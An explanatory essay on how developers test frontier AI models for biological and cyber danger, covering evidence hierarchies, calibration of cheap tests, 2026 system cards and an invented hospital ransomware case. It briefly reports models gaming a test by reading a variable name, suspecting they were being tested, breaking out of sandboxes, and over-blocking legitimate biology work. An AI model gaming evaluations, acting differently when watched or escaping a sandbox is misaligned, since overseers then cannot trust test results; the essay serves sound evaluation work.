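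Developers can also rule out a capability by comparing a model with a stronger one. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 hadn't reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, because the model was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

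### Raising the bar after each pass

If passing a test proves little, a developer can respond to every pass by building a harder test. Critics worry that models could pass every existing test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify major action. They would rather first agree on a trial so demanding that a positive result would justify even drastic measures, and prepare it before anyone needs it.

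The tests have become harder. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two cyber benchmarks because models had saturated them. It also replaced two of its three tests for the higher of its two biological thresholds. A developer can have good reasons to replace a test. In one of the retired biology tests, some versions of the model inferred from the phrase "single_true" in a variable's name that exactly one answer was correct. Replacing a test becomes a problem only if passing the old one never led to any action.

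The main reply to the critics is that developers can apply safeguards before they have proof of a dangerous capability, and some have. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, according to the model's *System card* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. OpenAI tightened its internal controls on the model well before releasing it in September.

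The burden of precaution falls mostly on people doing legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to curb false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further drop of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

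Those filters were fairly easy to loosen, so a developer can reasonably add them on weak evidence. Other decisions are harder to reverse. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a company often can't take back a model once it has published the weights. Halting development would cost far more than adding a filter, so companies will want stronger evidence before they do it. The critics' proposal to agree on a demanding trial in advance is most useful for decisions like these.

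### A hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom. "Evals" are second from the bottom; they measure a model's abilities on a computer and range from multiple-choice exams to long agent tasks. Real-world uplift studies are third, and incidents or near-misses are at the top. SecureBio leaves out demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation, because it sees them as a way to communicate evidence.

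SecureBio argues that evals are worth running even though uplift studies are more convincing. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a study once a year, but not for every model. SecureBio compares evals to the test-tube experiments that drug developers run before clinical trials.

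The claim holds up well for ruling out capabilities and for tracking new models, but SecureBio's fixed order can mislead. Active Site's laboratory trial of mid-2025 models would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. For a decision about a 2026 model, seeing that model clearly fail a relevant, well-elicited question set would be more reassuring than the trial's null result. SecureBio partly accepts this point. It warns that people may read a null result as "no risk" when the study couldn't have detected the risk, and it considers very small trials hardly better than anecdotes.

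The order also fits biology better than cybersecurity. A written answer about a virus is a long way from a working virus, but a program that breaks into a browser in a test may break into the same browser elsewhere. When an agent can carry out the harmful act by itself, testing the agent alone may give stronger evidence than a trial with novices.

Incidents are at the top of the hierarchy, but they can also be hard to interpret. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. This doesn't show that they intended to make a weapon or that Claude gave them help they couldn't have found elsewhere. It does fit SecureBio's guess that the first people to cause harm this way will already be nearly capable of it, in which case trials with complete novices test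 the wrong people.

### Calibrating cheap tests

Evaluators can use an expensive trial to calibrate cheap tests. SecureBio calls such tests "correlates of uplift", after the blood markers that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Evaluators start by finding where a model helped or misled participants. In Active Site's cloning task, for example, many participants used the wrong pieces of DNA. An evaluator could turn the choice of DNA pieces into a short computer test, check that the 2025 models fail it, and then give it to each new model.

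With enough trials, evaluators could also make the kind of numerical forecast that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. In a hypothetical example, evaluators run two trials with different models and compare the results with those from a cheap test.

| Model | Score on the cheap test | Novices who succeed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 35% |

Each extra point on the test goes with 0.75 points of success:

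predicted success = 20% + 0.75 × (score − 40%)

A new model that scores 50% should therefore have a success rate of about 27.5%, and one that scores 90% should have a rate of 57.5%. The first forecast is much safer because 50% lies between two scores that the trials covered. A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit gives no estimate of the error. A third trial could show how far off the line is.

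The calibration stops being valid when the conditions behind it change. A new model may score higher than any model in the trials, or it may recognise the test and behave differently. Users may switch from chatbots to agents. The questions may leak, or a developer may train a model to do well or badly on them. SecureBio also warns that usefulness can jump once a model passes some level of ability, as happened with coding agents, and a line fitted to weaker models would not predict the jump.

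Scores on a test can also stop changing from one model to the next. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology uplift trial in which participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, within two points of the later Mythos 5 and Opus 5. A forecast based on these scores would predict nearly the same uplift for all three models. Only another trial or a harder test could show whether that forecast is right.

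### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, uses two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra make a similar distinction between novices and experts.

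| Judgment | Environments that informed it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology: CB-1 but not CB-2 | Human-run evaluations; automated tests for each threshold |
| Anthropic, cyber: its strongest model so far | Four benchmarks: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym |
| OpenAI, biology: High but not Critical | Four question sets and four prediction tasks; expert probing and agent tasks by SecureBio; earlier laboratory studies |
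| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Public and internal benchmarks; attacks on real software in a laboratory; sealed tests by Irregular |

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology because it passed three of four question sets. Astra passed only two if refusals don't count as correct answers, and OpenAI suspects that two of the three sets it passed are saturated. This is weak evidence that Astra is dangerous, but it is enough to justify a precaution. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

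To judge whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI had it predict the results of biological experiments. Astra missed all four thresholds, even in a version trained not to refuse. Its closest result was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600, on a task about packaging the shells of viruses used in gene therapy. OpenAI found the thresholds for the three newer tasks hard to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. These tasks cover biological design, but an expert's project could also stall on laboratory work or organisation. Neither company could rely on a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model, since none seems to have appeared.

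The cyber judgment rests on much more direct evidence. A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack widely used software and were not allowed to give it ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

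Irregular's results look less alarming. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest, and it never broke into a fully hardened target. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. The targets also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. When deciding whether a model has a capability, though, a few verified successes under realistic conditions outweigh many failures elsewhere. Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems is a matter of judgment.

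Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported a test against human defenders or a trial of how much the model helps less skilled attackers as part of its cyber judgment. These omissions matter little for OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model can do alone. They would matter more to a hospital estimating its own risk. None of Anthropic's four cyber benchmarks is a simulated network, so they provide little evidence about long attacks.

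As a result of these decisions, OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5 and chose a wider margin for its cyber filters, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. It also classed one result as inconclusive. A version of the model without safeguards reached the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Under the procedure above, the next step after such a result is a trial with real people, if its outcome could change what Anthropic does.

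Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the company tested them for longer and with new types of evaluation. According to Help Net Security, the models said they suspected they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. This makes good behaviour in those tests harder to interpret.

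### An invented case: ransom and a hospital

A developer has to decide whether to offer a new model's full cyber abilities to every customer or only to vetted security firms. It is concerned about a small criminal group that wants to shut down a regional hospital's computers for ransom. The group's members can buy stolen passwords, rent file-locking software and install an AI agent. None of them knows how to get from one stolen account to control of a whole network without being noticed, so the developer tests the model on that step.

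The developer decides that a success rate of 10% would be too high for open access, and writes down three stages before running anything.

| Stage | Approximate cost | Rule set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 private challenges, five attempts each | $2,000 | Two or fewer solved: open access. Otherwise, vetted access for now and go to the next stage | 31 solved |
| 30 runs on a sealed network with automatic alarms | $2,900 | No unnoticed success: open access. Ten or more: vetted access, no further tests. Otherwise, go to the next stage | 4 unnoticed successes |
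| 30 runs against security staff | $45,000 | No success: open access. Otherwise, vetted access | 2 successes |

A very low score in the first stage could have ended the process, since a model that solves almost none of the challenges is unlikely to succeed on a whole network. Solving 31 of them shows only that the model has many of the separate skills. The developer switches on the restriction at this point, without waiting for proof that the model can combine them.

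On the sealed network, the agent takes control in 12 of 30 runs, but in 8 of those it sets off a serious alarm first. The four unnoticed successes give a rate of 13%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 31%, so the true rate could easily be above or below the limit. The developer also runs the best freely downloadable model on the same network 30 times, and it never succeeds unnoticed. If the downloadable model had done as well as the new one, restricting the new one would have done little to protect the hospital.

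The last stage costs up to $45,000 because two defenders at $50 an hour watch each of the 30 runs for up to 15 hours. It is worth paying for only because the result could still lift the restriction, and the developer expects the restriction to cost far more than that in lost sales. Six teams of defenders take five runs each so that they don't learn the attack.

The rule for this stage deliberately favors keeping restrictions, because the developer can lift a restriction later but can't undo an attack on a hospital. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no success in 30 independent runs would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the developer would rarely open access by mistake. If the true rate were only 2%, the developer would see at least one success about 45% of the time and keep a restriction it considers unnecessary at that rate.

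The agent succeeds twice, so the developer gives only vetted firms the full cyber abilities. The two successes don't prove that criminals would succeed at a real hospital, whose network and staff would differ from those in the test. The developer schedules a new review for six months later, or earlier if a freely downloadable model succeeds on the same network.

### What a report must disclose

Outsiders can judge such a decision only if they know how the developer reached it. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in drawing up STREAM, a reporting standard for question sets and other benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields. The table applies STREAM's six groups of requirements to the hospital case.

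| STREAM group | What a report should state | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat, an example task, and which results would rule the capability in or out | The criminal group, one sample challenge and the three rules |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and type of items, how graders score them, and quality checks | What counts as control of the network and as a serious alarm |
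| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, and methods for getting its best work | Filters off; the agent's tools and token limit |
| Performance | Typical and best results, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | 4 of 30, with its interval |
| Baseline | Who or what the model is compared with, and under what conditions | The downloadable model's 30 runs |
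| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would overturn it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements | Vetted access, and the conditions for a new review |

STREAM measures the quality of a report, so a developer could meet every requirement while using a test that has nothing to do with the real obstacle. A report on a network test also needs details that matter less for a question set, such as internet access, the starting position and the skill of the defenders. For a human trial, readers need to know how the evaluators recruited participants and what the control group could use.

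Publishing every detail of a test could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information about biological tests into three tiers. The public would see the research question, general methods, participants' background, main findings and limitations. Trusted experts and agencies would also see full threat models and detailed methods. Specific weaknesses in a model, private question sets and training data would stay with the developer and a few others who need them, such as government agencies. Some items can move between tiers depending on the result. For example, a developer might normally name the model it tested but withhold the name if the test exposed a weakness that criminals could use.

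The two schemes differ on how much a public report should disclose about elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want it described in adequate detail, while the Forum generally reserves the details for trusted experts, although it notes that many experts wanted them published. Secrecy is most harmful when a developer says that a model lacks a capability, because readers can't tell whether the model is incapable or was poorly tested. The Forum says some experts think such claims call for more openness, and there is also less to hide if the model really can't do the task.

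Two compromises would help. The Forum suggests publishing the amount of effort, such as the hours spent improving the agent, without the exact methods. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the independent body that sees the sensitive details provide a statement for the public report. The developer in the hospital case could release its rules, costs and success counts, and let a government institute inspect the network map and the two successful attacks.
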